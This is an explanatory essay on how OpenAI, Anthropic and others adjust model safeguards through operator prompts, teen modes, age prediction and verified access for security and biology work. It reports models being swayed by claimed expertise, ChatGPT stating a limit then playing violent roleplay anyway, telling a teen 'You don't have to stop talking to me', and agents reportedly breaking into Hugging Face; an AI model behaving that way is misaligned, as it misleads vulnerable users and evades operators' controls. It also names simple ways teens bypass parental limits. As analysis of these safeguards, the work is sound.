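Suppose someone asks how much of the painkiller paracetamol (acetaminophen) an adult can take in a day, and how much is dangerous. The answer can prevent an accidental overdose, but it can also help someone plan a deliberate one.

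In a general assistant, the model should give the usual maximum dose on the packet, warn that many cold remedies contain the same drug, and suggest that anyone with liver disease ask a pharmacist. But if the user has just written about losing a job and seeing no way forward, the second half of the question may indicate a risk of suicide. The 2025 Spec has a similar example, in which a user who has lost a job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy a rope. In both cases, the model should respond to that risk before anything else, and no operator can switch off that rule.

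The children's tutor should treat the question as outside its job and suggest asking a parent or a pharmacist. A system prompt limiting it to schoolwork is enough reason to do this, even if the company never thought about medicines. But that limit no longer applies if the child writes that a younger brother has just swallowed a packet of tablets. OpenAI makes preventing imminent harm a root rule, and Anthropic's constitution similarly protects emergency information, so the tutor should tell the child to call for help at once.

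The operator of the clinicians' tool has told the model that all users are hospital staff and has turned off the advice to consult a professional, since the users are professionals themselves. The model can discuss toxic doses by body weight and the timing of treatment. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI has also offered API customers healthcare configurations of its models since late November, which can search a dedicated index of medical evidence and cite what they find.

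If the hospital buys the model through Azure, a nurse's question about fatal doses could still trigger the content filter's self-harm category, even if the system prompt says who is asking. The hospital would then have to raise the filter's threshold or apply to Microsoft. An operator can make the product stricter through either the system prompt or the filter, but can loosen it only if both allow the content.

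### How reliably models follow operators

All of this describes how models should behave, but OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully match the Spec. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), from the German technology site KIberblick, notes that the same caveat accompanies the October 2026 version. OpenAI usually writes the Spec for behaviour up to three months ahead, so training can lag behind it. OpenAI says training can also accidentally teach the wrong behaviour and can't cover every situation that hundreds of millions of users produce. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave wrongly in new situations.

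Academic tests from 2025 found that models often fail to give the right instruction priority. *IHEval* (Zhang et al., 2025) used 3,538 examples in which instructions from different levels either agreed or conflicted. When they conflicted, the best open-weight model chose correctly only 48% of the time. *Control Illusion* (Geng et al., 2025) tested six leading models with contradictory instructions about simple matters such as formatting, and found that placing an instruction in the system prompt did not reliably give it priority. Appeals to authority or expertise in the text influenced the models more than whether an instruction came from the system prompt or the user.

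Those models are now old, and a conflict over formatting is not a safety failure. Developers have since trained models directly on conflicts of this kind. But the result about expertise still matters for the medication example, because a user might add "I'm a senior consultant" to get round an operator's limit.

More recent evidence comes mainly from the developers. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents OpenAI's own test suite, which is designed to cover as many of the Spec's requirements as possible with a few representative scenarios each. OpenAI reports that newer models broadly do better than older ones. It believes the improvement is real, though it notes that a small part comes from judging older models by rules written after they were made. Such a suite can show that a model has misinterpreted a rule, but it is much less useful for estimating how often a persistent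 teenager will get the answers out of a maths tutor.

Rare failures matter because they add up when a product is used at scale. If an AI tutor followed its instructions in 99% of cases and pupils tried to get around them 100,000 times a term, it would still fail 1,000 times. That is tolerable for homework, but where failures could do more harm, an operator would want a check outside the model too.

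There is less evidence on how much system prompts change refusals. Anthropic's tests of the claude.ai prompt showed that a prompt can make a model more careful, but not how much less careful an operator's prompt can make it, which matters more for misuse. A useful study would give one model the same requests with no system prompt, with a prompt that truthfully describes the users as professionals, and with a prompt that does so falsely, then publish the refusal rate for each.

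### Can a developer believe what an operator says about its users?

The best argument for operator settings is that they can reflect what a business knows about its users and safeguards, which a single level of caution for everyone would ignore. OpenAI points out that a model rarely knows a user's full situation, what the user will do with the answer, or what safeguards exist outside the conversation. A hospital knows all of this about its own staff. It issues their logins, can discipline them, and has a pharmacist who checks prescriptions.

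The objection is that a developer sees only the hospital's text. Anyone who can set up billing can write that all users are nurses, and someone with bad intentions can be both operator and user. Because the claim is so easy to make, it does little by itself to distinguish the hospital from an impostor.

In its constitution, Anthropic addresses part of this problem by asking Claude to look harder at instructions that unlock something than at instructions that ask for more care. A false claim that users are children would only make Claude somewhat less helpful, while a false claim that they are doctors could do more harm. Anthropic also asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message in a given context and to choose the best response for all of them. An operator's description of its users changes who is likely to be in that group, though it doesn't prove anything about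 an individual. For example, few people would set up an API account and write a fake hospital prompt to learn a toxic dose that they could find in a reference book.

OpenAI acknowledges that users can get around a refusal by changing how they frame a request. Under the 2025 Spec, the model should refuse to give tips on getting away with shoplifting but should tell a shopkeeper which methods to look out for, though a thief could pose as a shopkeeper. The company treats this as misuse by a person rather than a fault in the model, and relies on its usage policies and action against accounts. This is sensible for shoplifting, where a second offence is likely and each one does little damage, but closing an account afterwards does not remedy a harm that is serious even if it happens only once.

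Whether an operator can safely unlock something without proof therefore depends on what a dishonest operator would gain by lying. For drug doses, harsh feedback or violent fiction, a liar gains little that other sources don't offer, and unlocking them gives honest operators a usable product. The main danger is to users, who may be ill or desperate, so the rules on self-harm stay fixed. A false claim that a company's users are virologists could do much more harm, so both OpenAI and Anthropic ask for proof before relaxing any safeguards in such cases.

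## Consumer apps: teen modes and age prediction

In the consumer app, no operator tells the model who the users are, so the developer has to work it out. For ChatGPT, that largely means identifying users under 18. OpenAI's terms allow anyone aged 13 or over to use ChatGPT, and since 18 August 2026 users aged 13 to 17 have had ChatGPT for Teens, a separate channel that runs on the same models as the adult version. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), an assessment by an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families, describes it as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features that OpenAI turns on for some accounts.

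### How ChatGPT decides who is a teenager

The simplest evidence of a user's age is the age they give at sign-up. Anyone who enters an age from 13 to 17 goes straight into the teen version. ChatGPT seems not to verify the age, since Common Sense Media's testers registered as 13 and as 19 without having to show proof.

To find teenagers who claim to be adults, OpenAI uses age prediction, a separate AI model that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals as the account's age, the times of day when the user is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics of conversation. None of these signals proves much alone, since a teacher preparing algebra lessons at four in the afternoon may look much like a pupil doing algebra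 homework.

The prediction can change over time, so an account may move into the teen version after months in the adult one. OpenAI then emails the user and offers a way to prove adulthood through Persona, an outside identity-checking company. Depending on the country, Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government document or both. Once Persona confirms the user is an adult, OpenAI lifts the teen protections and stops running age prediction on the account. An adult who prefers not to verify their age can usually keep using the teen version.

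OpenAI's stated policy is to give people the teen version when it is unsure of their age. This mistakenly places more adults in the teen version but fewer minors in the adult one.

### What changes for a teen account

The teen version reduces graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent roleplay, and material that promotes extreme beauty standards or unhealthy dieting. OpenAI says it shows no advertisements in these accounts. When a teenager asks the app to do their homework, it may suggest Study mode, which gives hints and questions instead of answers.

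The model also has to follow the under-18 principles that OpenAI added to its Model Spec in December 2025. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets out four commitments: put teenagers' safety first, even when it conflicts with other goals; encourage offline relationships and sources of help; treat teenagers neither as small children nor as adults; and set clear expectations. The model should take extra care in areas such as self-harm, drugs and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. OpenAI tightened the principles in August 2026. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness.

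Parents get further controls if they link their account to their teenager's. Both must agree to the link, and either can end it at any time, though the parent gets a notice if the teenager does. The table lists the main settings from OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*.

| Setting | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce sensitive content | On | Applies extra content limits; some parents can turn it off, but the teenager can't |
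| Quiet hours | Off | Blocks ChatGPT at times the parent chooses |
| Study hours | Off | Starts new chats in Study mode at chosen times, without blocking ordinary use |
| Memory, voice and image generation | On, with regional exceptions for memory | The parent can turn each one off |
| Improve the model for everyone | On | Lets OpenAI use the teenager's conversations to improve its models |
| Safety notifications | On | Alert the parent to some serious concerns, without showing the conversation |

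These defaults do more to protect teenagers from content than to protect their data.

Trained staff review concerns about self-harm or disordered eating before OpenAI alerts a parent. This spares families some false alarms but takes time. Alerts about disordered eating cover only ordinary chats, not the app's Work mode or Codex, so the same message from a teenager can lead to an alert in one part of the product but not in another.

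### How many people the system gets wrong

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service has 1,000,000 accounts and that 10% belong to minors. Its age prediction catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. The service puts 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults in teen mode and misses 10,000 minors. Because adults outnumber minors nine to one, a third of the accounts in teen mode belong to adults, even though the system is right about 95% of adults.

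Adults make up a larger share of the people moved if many teenagers state their real age. If 60,000 of the minors do, the system has to find the other 40,000 among 940,000 accounts registered as adult. With the same error rates, it catches 36,000 minors and flags 45,000 adults, so most of the people it moves are adults. The service could require stronger evidence before moving anyone, but it would then miss more minors.

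The real system may be close to this example. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, says the system classed roughly 12% of minors as adults "at times". It also reports about 100 million under-age users a week, around a tenth of the billion or more now claimed for ChatGPT. If the error rate applied to all these minors, the system would class about 12 million of them as adults. Fewer would end up in the adult version, because some state their age truthfully.

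There is no comparable figure for adults, and OpenAI says only that age prediction "is not perfect". When the system rolled out worldwide, TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some adults were getting stuck in teen mode, but complaints don't show how common the problem is. Even a 1% error rate would affect nine million of the around 900 million adult users. OpenAI ought to publish both rates, since the 12% figure means little unless readers know how many adults the system flagged as minors to achieve it.

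### What independent tests found

The most detailed test comes from Common Sense Media, which had been testing teen accounts for weeks when OpenAI announced the new version. It then reran the same prompts, bringing the total to more than 4,000. Most of the accounts were for fictional users aged 13 to 17 who had stated their age.

The testers also registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and then posed as young adolescents. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts on topics such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and told ChatGPT they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but none of the accounts moved to the teen version.

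If the system missed minors at random 12% of the time, it would miss three in a row only about once in 600 tries. However, these accounts were not a random sample because adults ran them, and the system may need more than a week of history. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's policy of choosing the teen version when in doubt, because a user who says she is 13 surely creates some doubt. Fowler (2026) presents the findings for the institute that ran the test in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, and argues that OpenAI must identify teenagers much faster or require stronger age checks at the start.

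The main question for accounts that did get the teen version was how ChatGPT responded to a teenager in trouble. Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline. The table shows how often the replies to those 201 prompts contained each kind of help.

| The reply included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
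| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any hotline, professional or general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The fall from 77% to 74% amounts to about six prompts, which could easily be chance. Some of the changes on particular subjects are too large to be easily explained by chance. On depression, the share of replies naming a hotline fell from 63% to 3%, while on substance use it rose from 4% to 58%. The share of replies with a follow-up question, such as whether the teenager felt faint, fell from nearly all to 13%. The clinicians still judged much of the advice sound, and in places better than before.

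The teen settings may not have caused the difference. Common Sense Media acknowledges that any change in the underlying model between July and late September would also affect the comparison. This is quite possible, since OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* show that GPT-5.6 Sol began rolling out in ChatGPT on 9 July, four days before the first tests. Running the same prompts on adult accounts in both periods would have helped separate the two effects. The test is good evidence of what a teenager received in September, but weaker evidence of what the teen version changed.

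Parental alerts performed poorly in tests. Testers opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent, and held explicit conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for five minutes to an hour, but no parent received an alert. Longer-running accounts produced four alerts, two before the launch and two after. The two pre-launch alerts arrived three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure.

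Common Sense Media concludes that alerts depend more on a history of worrying conversations than on how serious any one conversation is. OpenAI replied that newly linked accounts need about three hours before alerts can work. This delay can't explain every failure, because some of the test accounts had been linked for longer, but it weakens Common Sense Media's conclusion. A better test would link the accounts, wait a day and then start the conversation.

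Teenagers could easily avoid several of the other limits. They could leave parent-set Study hours by deleting the "@study" tag from a message, and get around Quiet hours by changing the device's time zone. When parental controls first appeared, Consumer Reports pointed out that a child could also open a second account or use ChatGPT without logging in.

The model refused every request for romantic or sexual roleplay, before and after the launch, but with violent roleplay it sometimes stated a limit and then played the scene anyway. When a tester wrote that friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It gave this answer both before and after OpenAI tightened the rules on emotional dependence.

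Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for under-18s, compared with "High Risk" in October 2025. The worse rating doesn't by itself show that the product got worse, because the new assessment includes mental-health tests that were previously rated separately, and ChatGPT had already been rated unacceptable for that purpose. The institute discloses that its funders include makers of some of the products it evaluates, and it also campaigns for child-safety laws. These interests could bias its ratings in opposite directions, and the published prompts and percentages are more useful than the overall label.

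### How other companies treat minors

Other developers' chatbots, like OpenAI's, give weak support to teenagers in distress. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) covered ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, using teen accounts where the companies offered them. The chatbots had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide, but they missed warning signs of conditions including eating disorders and psychosis.

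Google offers Gemini to teenagers with extra protections and has a version for children under 13, which parents control through their own Google accounts. Parental set-up gives Google better evidence of a young child's age than a guess from behaviour would, but it doesn't guarantee that the product is suitable. Common Sense Media rates both versions "High Risk" in *Youth AI Safety Institute*, a list of its assessments.

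Anthropic allows only adults to use the Claude app. At the end of 2025 it said that it uses classifiers to flag users who say they are minors, and that it disables accounts it confirms belong to minors. This policy avoids the need to design a teen version, but a 15-year-old who goes undetected gets the adult product, and one whose account is disabled may switch to another company's app.

A Florida mother sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, over the death of her 14-year-old son. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship, according to KPUG 1170, an American radio station. In November 2025 the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, but left them some other features. A stricter rule seems sensible here, because emotional attachment is a large part of what such a product offers.

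### The laws behind the practice

The minimum age of 13 largely reflects an American privacy law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which requires online services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from younger children. A newer California law, SB 243, covers companion chatbots, defined as those able to meet a user's social needs. When a company knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. It must also take measures against sexually explicit material for these users. Because these duties depend on what the company knows, the law gives companies some reason to avoid finding out which users are minors.

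The GUARD Act, a bipartisan bill in the US Senate, would go further by banning minors from companion chatbots and requiring age verification. Lawsuits add to the pressure. Fowler counts at least a dozen that allege ChatGPT fuelled delusions or contributed to self-harm or suicide. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, has also been investigating how chatbots affect children.

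The White House has pushed against state regulation. Common Sense Media is campaigning against an executive order that it says would stop states from passing laws on children and AI. In Europe, OpenAI has asked lawmakers to require age-appropriate versions and age checks that protect privacy, which would oblige its competitors to do roughly what OpenAI already does.

### Why these protections stop at the app

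An AI tutor that another company builds on the same model gets almost none of these protections. Age prediction works on ChatGPT accounts, which the tutor's pupils don't need, and the parental controls and alerts are part of the ChatGPT app.

The model's trained refusals still apply when other developers build on it. OpenAI's usage policies also bind those developers by contract and prohibit, among other things, exposing minors to graphic sexual or violent content. But the developers have to find out who their users are and add any further safeguards.

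OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduces ready-made rules on six subjects, including dangerous challenges and romantic or violent roleplay. Operators can use the rules with gpt-oss-safeguard, a classifier they can download and run themselves, to screen messages as they arrive or review them later. OpenAI describes the rules as a starting point and says they don't reflect all of its own safeguards.

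OpenAI leaves the choice to operators because they know their products best. That works for a tutoring firm with a school's class list, but not for the developer of a small chat app who has never asked users their ages and may not know the rules exist.

### Objections to checking age

Even accurate age prediction raises a privacy objection, because OpenAI has to analyse people's habits and conversation topics to estimate their age. Users who object can verify their age through Persona instead, if their account has that option, but they have to submit a selfie or a document. OpenAI says that it receives only a date of birth or an age estimate, never the selfie or document, and that Persona deletes the images within seven days. This reduces the damage from a breach, but users still have to trust a second company.

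Verification can also make an error permanent. A critic quoted in Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts* notes that a teenager who passes as an adult leaves teen mode entirely. OpenAI then stops running age prediction on the account, so the teenager's later behaviour won't correct the mistake.

Elgan (2026) argues in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* that if OpenAI knows how to make ChatGPT less harmful, it should do so for adults too. OpenAI's answer is that it wants to "treat adults like adults". That is a good reason to let a novelist write a violent scene, but a weaker reason to let the model imply to adults that it has feelings, since few legitimate uses depend on that. Where adults would lose little from a protection, applying it to everyone would also cover the teenagers whom age prediction misses.

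### Adult content raises the cost of a mistake

The harm from mistaking a minor for an adult depends on how much the adult version differs from the teen version. Currently, a 15-year-old who passes as an adult gets a version of ChatGPT that still restricts erotica. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a planned "adult mode" that would allow erotic conversations.

OpenAI's wellbeing advisers objected unanimously in January 2026, arguing that erotica could make users emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to access it, according to The Decoder. With a 12% error rate, age prediction might have let in millions of teenagers who had not tried to get around it. The company delayed the launch twice. In March, The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reported that OpenAI had shelved the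 plan indefinitely. The company wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment first, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). In September the feature still had no launch date and the existing restrictions remained, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

If OpenAI revives the plan, it could open adult mode to everyone age prediction has not flagged, or only to people who have proved their age. In the invented example, the first rule would admit 10,000 minors. The second would admit only minors who could fool the identity check, but every adult who wanted the feature would have to show their face or a document.

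## Verified access for security and biology researchers

A passport can prove that someone is an adult, but not whether they will use an exploit to test a hospital's network or to steal from it. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore also ask applicants who they work for, what their work is and how well they protect their accounts before loosening safeguards for security or biology work.

Anthropic and OpenAI both lift filters for approved users on the models they sell to everyone, and OpenAI also supplies separate models trained for the work. Lifting filters does not remove any refusals the developer trained into the model. OpenAI's troubleshooting guide for Daybreak lists two kinds of block that approved users may still encounter: OpenAI may stop or reroute a request at the system level, or the model may answer but decline to help. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*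 (2026) describes the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, as GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails, so Blue mainly removes the first kind of block.

Further training can reduce the second kind. In an OpenAI test of advanced security requests, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% and the standard version of Sol completed 1.5%, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model*. Separating the effect of the training from that of the filters would also require Sol's score under Blue.

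### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI began its verified access programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. By June it had three levels. Everyone could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, verified defenders could use the same model with fewer refusals, and a smaller group could use GPT-5.5-Cyber for offensive work such as writing exploits. OpenAI thought the middle level was enough for the vast majority of legitimate defensive work.

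The specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was only slightly better than the general model, GPT-5.5, at some tasks. TestingCatalog's *OpenAI launches new security tools and updates GPT-5.5-Cyber* (2026) reports that it scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of work on software flaws, against 81.8% for GPT-5.5. The gap was wider on ExploitGym, which concerns exploits, at 39.5% to 25.95%. These results fit OpenAI's advice that most defenders don't need the specialised model.

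On 10 August, OpenAI introduced the current tiers, Blue and Red, alongside GPT-5.6-Cyber. Days earlier, it had delayed its next general model, Astra, because of the model's hacking abilities. OpenAI released Astra by September and added another specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November. The table condenses the grid OpenAI published in late November.

| Model | Standard access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
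|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red approval | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
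| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Existing customers only |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after a separate approval |

The newest general models probably need the higher tier because they are better at hacking. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for cybersecurity, one level below "Critical", because in tests it could find flaws and pieces of exploits but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a hardened target by itself. Astra was the first model that OpenAI (2026) rated "Critical", the top level. Blue accepts individuals, and OpenAI knows less about them than about a company with a contract and a security department. The damage an impostor could do through Blue depends on which model it gives them access to.

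Honest Blue users are at a disadvantage because they get reduced refusals only on older or smaller models. OpenAI says it is working to extend reduced refusals on Astra to Blue, but so far the gap has widened, because the exception for Blue users inside a Red-approved organisation covers GPT-6 Astra but not GPT-6.2 Astra.

### What OpenAI checks

An individual who applies for Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key. A passkey on a phone or in a password manager doesn't qualify, because OpenAI wants a credential that nobody can copy to another device. Anyone who later turns off the extra account security can lose access. To regain it, they must repeat the identity check and reapply, and approval isn't guaranteed.

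Organisations go through a separate review. OpenAI asks about their security capabilities, the work they plan to do and the workspace they will use. It also considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, so it can turn down an organisation that poses no danger but whose work it considers less important. A large contract doesn't guarantee approval. Only organisations can apply for Red, though OpenAI says a few individuals may have access as an exception.

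OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model that finds and confirms exploitable flaws and is trained to stay within the scope a researcher sets. Staying in scope matters when a model acts on its own, because a test of one server can spread to a neighbouring machine that belongs to somebody else. A Red organisation needs separate approval to use the model, and OpenAI must verify the organisation's security setup. API requests must come from internet addresses on an approved list, and a customer with zero data retention must also set up OpenAI's Private Safety Processing.

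### Why approval changes nothing at first

Approval for Daybreak loosens safeguards only once an administrator has enabled it for particular users or API projects and the user or the software has turned it on for the request. OpenAI doesn't allow Daybreak in an organisation's default API project.

The arrangement makes sense for a large company. Thousands of employees and several automated products might share the approved account, while perhaps twenty people do security work. If approval loosened safeguards for the whole account, the marketing department and the customer-service bot would get the exemption too. With the setting off by default, other traffic keeps the ordinary safeguards, and OpenAI can see which requests the customer regards as security work. This protects against carelessness more than malice, because a dishonest employee with access can turn the setting on.

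OpenAI also forbids approved customers from reselling the access or building it into products for their own customers. OpenAI has checked an approved security firm but not its clients, so a firm that offered them a chatbot with reduced refusals would in effect be approving users on OpenAI's behalf. OpenAI directs companies that want to serve outside customers to a separate partner programme.

Anthropic makes finer distinctions in its Cyber Verification Program. A company approved for internal work can apply to run a managed service, in which its staff operate the model and clients receive only finished reports or patches. It can also apply to sell a "constrained" product, whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model. It is more willing to allow a product when unchecked people have less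 control over the model. This seems better than banning all outside use, because a hospital that can't afford its own testers can still benefit from the strongest models through a firm that has access.

### From Project Glasswing to three tiers

Anthropic began by giving access to organisations it had largely chosen itself. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 7 April that partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation would use Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. It chose organisations based on how important the software was, since a flaw in a major operating system or browser exposes nearly everyone.

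In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to roughly 200. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), the new members included companies in power, water, healthcare and communications.

The Cyber Verification Program was open to applicants but offered less. In July it was a free, single-level scheme that covered only Opus and Sonnet models, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*. On 6 October Anthropic replaced the single level with three tiers, added Mythos to all of them and announced that Glasswing members would move into the highest tier.

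| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it unlocks | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming that a flaw is real | Authorised penetration testing and exploit writing | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
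| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

In every tier, Anthropic also bans mass destruction of data, physical damage and election interference. The company reviews each application for Specialized Access together with the US government. Running a power grid isn't enough to qualify, because most people who defend a grid don't need to practise attacking it.

To get Defense Access, an individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Red Team Access requires evidence of past work. An established testing firm can submit one proof in its own name, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. A small firm without one needs at least a year of business registration, public information about its services, two testers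 with recognised certificates, and a recent redacted report, contract or client reference. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check at the source and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

These documents make a false identity slow and expensive to build, since a fake testing firm would need a year of registration and two qualified accomplices. They also give Anthropic a named company to hold responsible, one with a business to lose. They don't prove good intentions, though, and a certified tester can still become a criminal.

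Anthropic also restricts access after approval. In Defense Access, API keys, the passwords that software uses, currently expire after seven days. From 15 December, that tier will bar static and long-lived keys and require phishing-resistant login. If an organisation exceeds its limit of users in the higher tiers, all its workspaces lose the exemption until it returns within the limit. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

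### The biology programmes

In biology, OpenAI first ran a small scheme, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, for institutions that already had service agreements with it. The program allowed models to give more detailed answers on dual-use subjects while still blocking help with weapons. OpenAI now offers life scientists two routes, one to its general models with looser limits and one to a separate model.

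OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers the general models and is open only to organisations. Applicants must prove their affiliation and their authority to apply, and the research must fit the institution's mission. Approved uses include vaccine development, genomics, public-health work and supervised teaching. The organisation attests that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff, and a named person who monitors for such misuse. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access. A false statement breaches the contract, and OpenAI can end access without a refund.

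In April 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life-science research. It is OpenAI's most capable model for that work, and eligible institutions can use it as a research preview. OpenAI's *Request access* adds a government ID check for the person who submits the form and requires institutions to limit the model to staff with a defined need. The research must also have a clear public benefit, which is a stricter condition than a legitimate purpose.

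Under Rosalind Biodefense, which began in May, OpenAI funds access for developers who build defences against pandemics and biological attacks. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* names Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which screens orders for synthetic DNA, among the first participants. OpenAI opened GPT-Rosalind at the same time to selected US government bodies and allied partners. It also gave access to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which works on faster vaccine development. Approved biodefence uses exclude dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a pathogen more harmful or transmissible. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) takes its definition of such research from a US executive order, so a change in American policy could change what a laboratory may ask the model.

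Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, lifts the biology filters on Mythos rather than supplying a separate biology model. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* reported the first participants in late August. At that time, biologists still waiting for the programme to open could apply for up to $50,000 in credits per project, but could spend them only on Opus-class models because Fable blocked professional biology.

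The biology programmes rely more on institutions than the cyber programmes do. An independent security researcher can get Blue or Defense Access with an identity check and a secure account, while an independent biologist can't apply for either of OpenAI's biology routes. People have long found serious software flaws while working at home, but most work with pathogens needs a laboratory, which normally has someone responsible for safety. The worst outcome is also more serious in biology, because a virus can't be patched like software after its release. The rule still excludes some harmless people, such as a computational biologist between jobs.

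### What participants have achieved

Project Glasswing has the most impressive results. Before the launch, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to find thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, would have let an attacker crash any machine running the system. Another flaw, in the widely used video program FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without catching the problem. By June, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 high or critical flaws, according to Tolomia (2026) in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*.

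Users stay exposed to a known flaw until someone fixes it. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* acknowledges that checking, reporting and patching flaws have become the bottleneck. Opus 4.8, a less capable public model, was already useful for this work. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news outlet, reported that Claude Security users had patched more than 2,100 flaws with it in three weeks. The two sources describe different things, but together they suggest that defenders need people and time to make repairs at least as much as they need another exemption.

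Both companies have put money into this problem. When it launched Glasswing, Anthropic donated $4 million to organisations that support open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. In September OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for essential services in the United States and abroad.

The launch announcement for Rosalind Biodefense described plans more than results. Fourth Eon was excited to test the model, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory was examining how such tools could help its scientists, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory intended to build the model into a protein-engineering platform. It takes much longer to show that vaccines and diagnostics work than to show that software patches do, so the lack of results in May is weak evidence about the programme's eventual value.

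### Mistakes in both directions

Before OpenAI introduced the new tiers, many defenders had complained of high refusal rates across the leading models, Axios reported. Approval helps, but OpenAI warns that approved users may still be blocked if a request looks like offensive security work or is too ambiguous. It asks them to report cases where its safeguards block clearly defensive work. Some failures come from setup mistakes, such as using a key from the wrong project or forgetting the toggle.

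OpenAI also found a technical fault in its verification process. It removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts, asked their owners to apply again, and apologised for what it called "our error". If the fault had let accounts through without a proper check, the model would have refused fewer requests from some people who hadn't proved who they were. Either way, researchers who had done nothing wrong lost access. This is a good reason to keep the most capable models out of the tier that relies most on automated checks.

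Misuse by approved users is harder to assess. OpenAI and Anthropic explain at length how they can withdraw access, but they don't report on their programme pages how often they have done so or why. In August The Next Web reported that OpenAI denied GPT-5.6-Cyber was involved when the company's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI was still investigating at the time. Even if the denial is right, it concerns one model in one incident and isn't evidence about how approved customers behave. If the companies regularly published figures on applications, approvals, withdrawals and confirmed misuse, outsiders could judge whether the checks work. The companies could do this without revealing how the checks operate.

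### Who is left out

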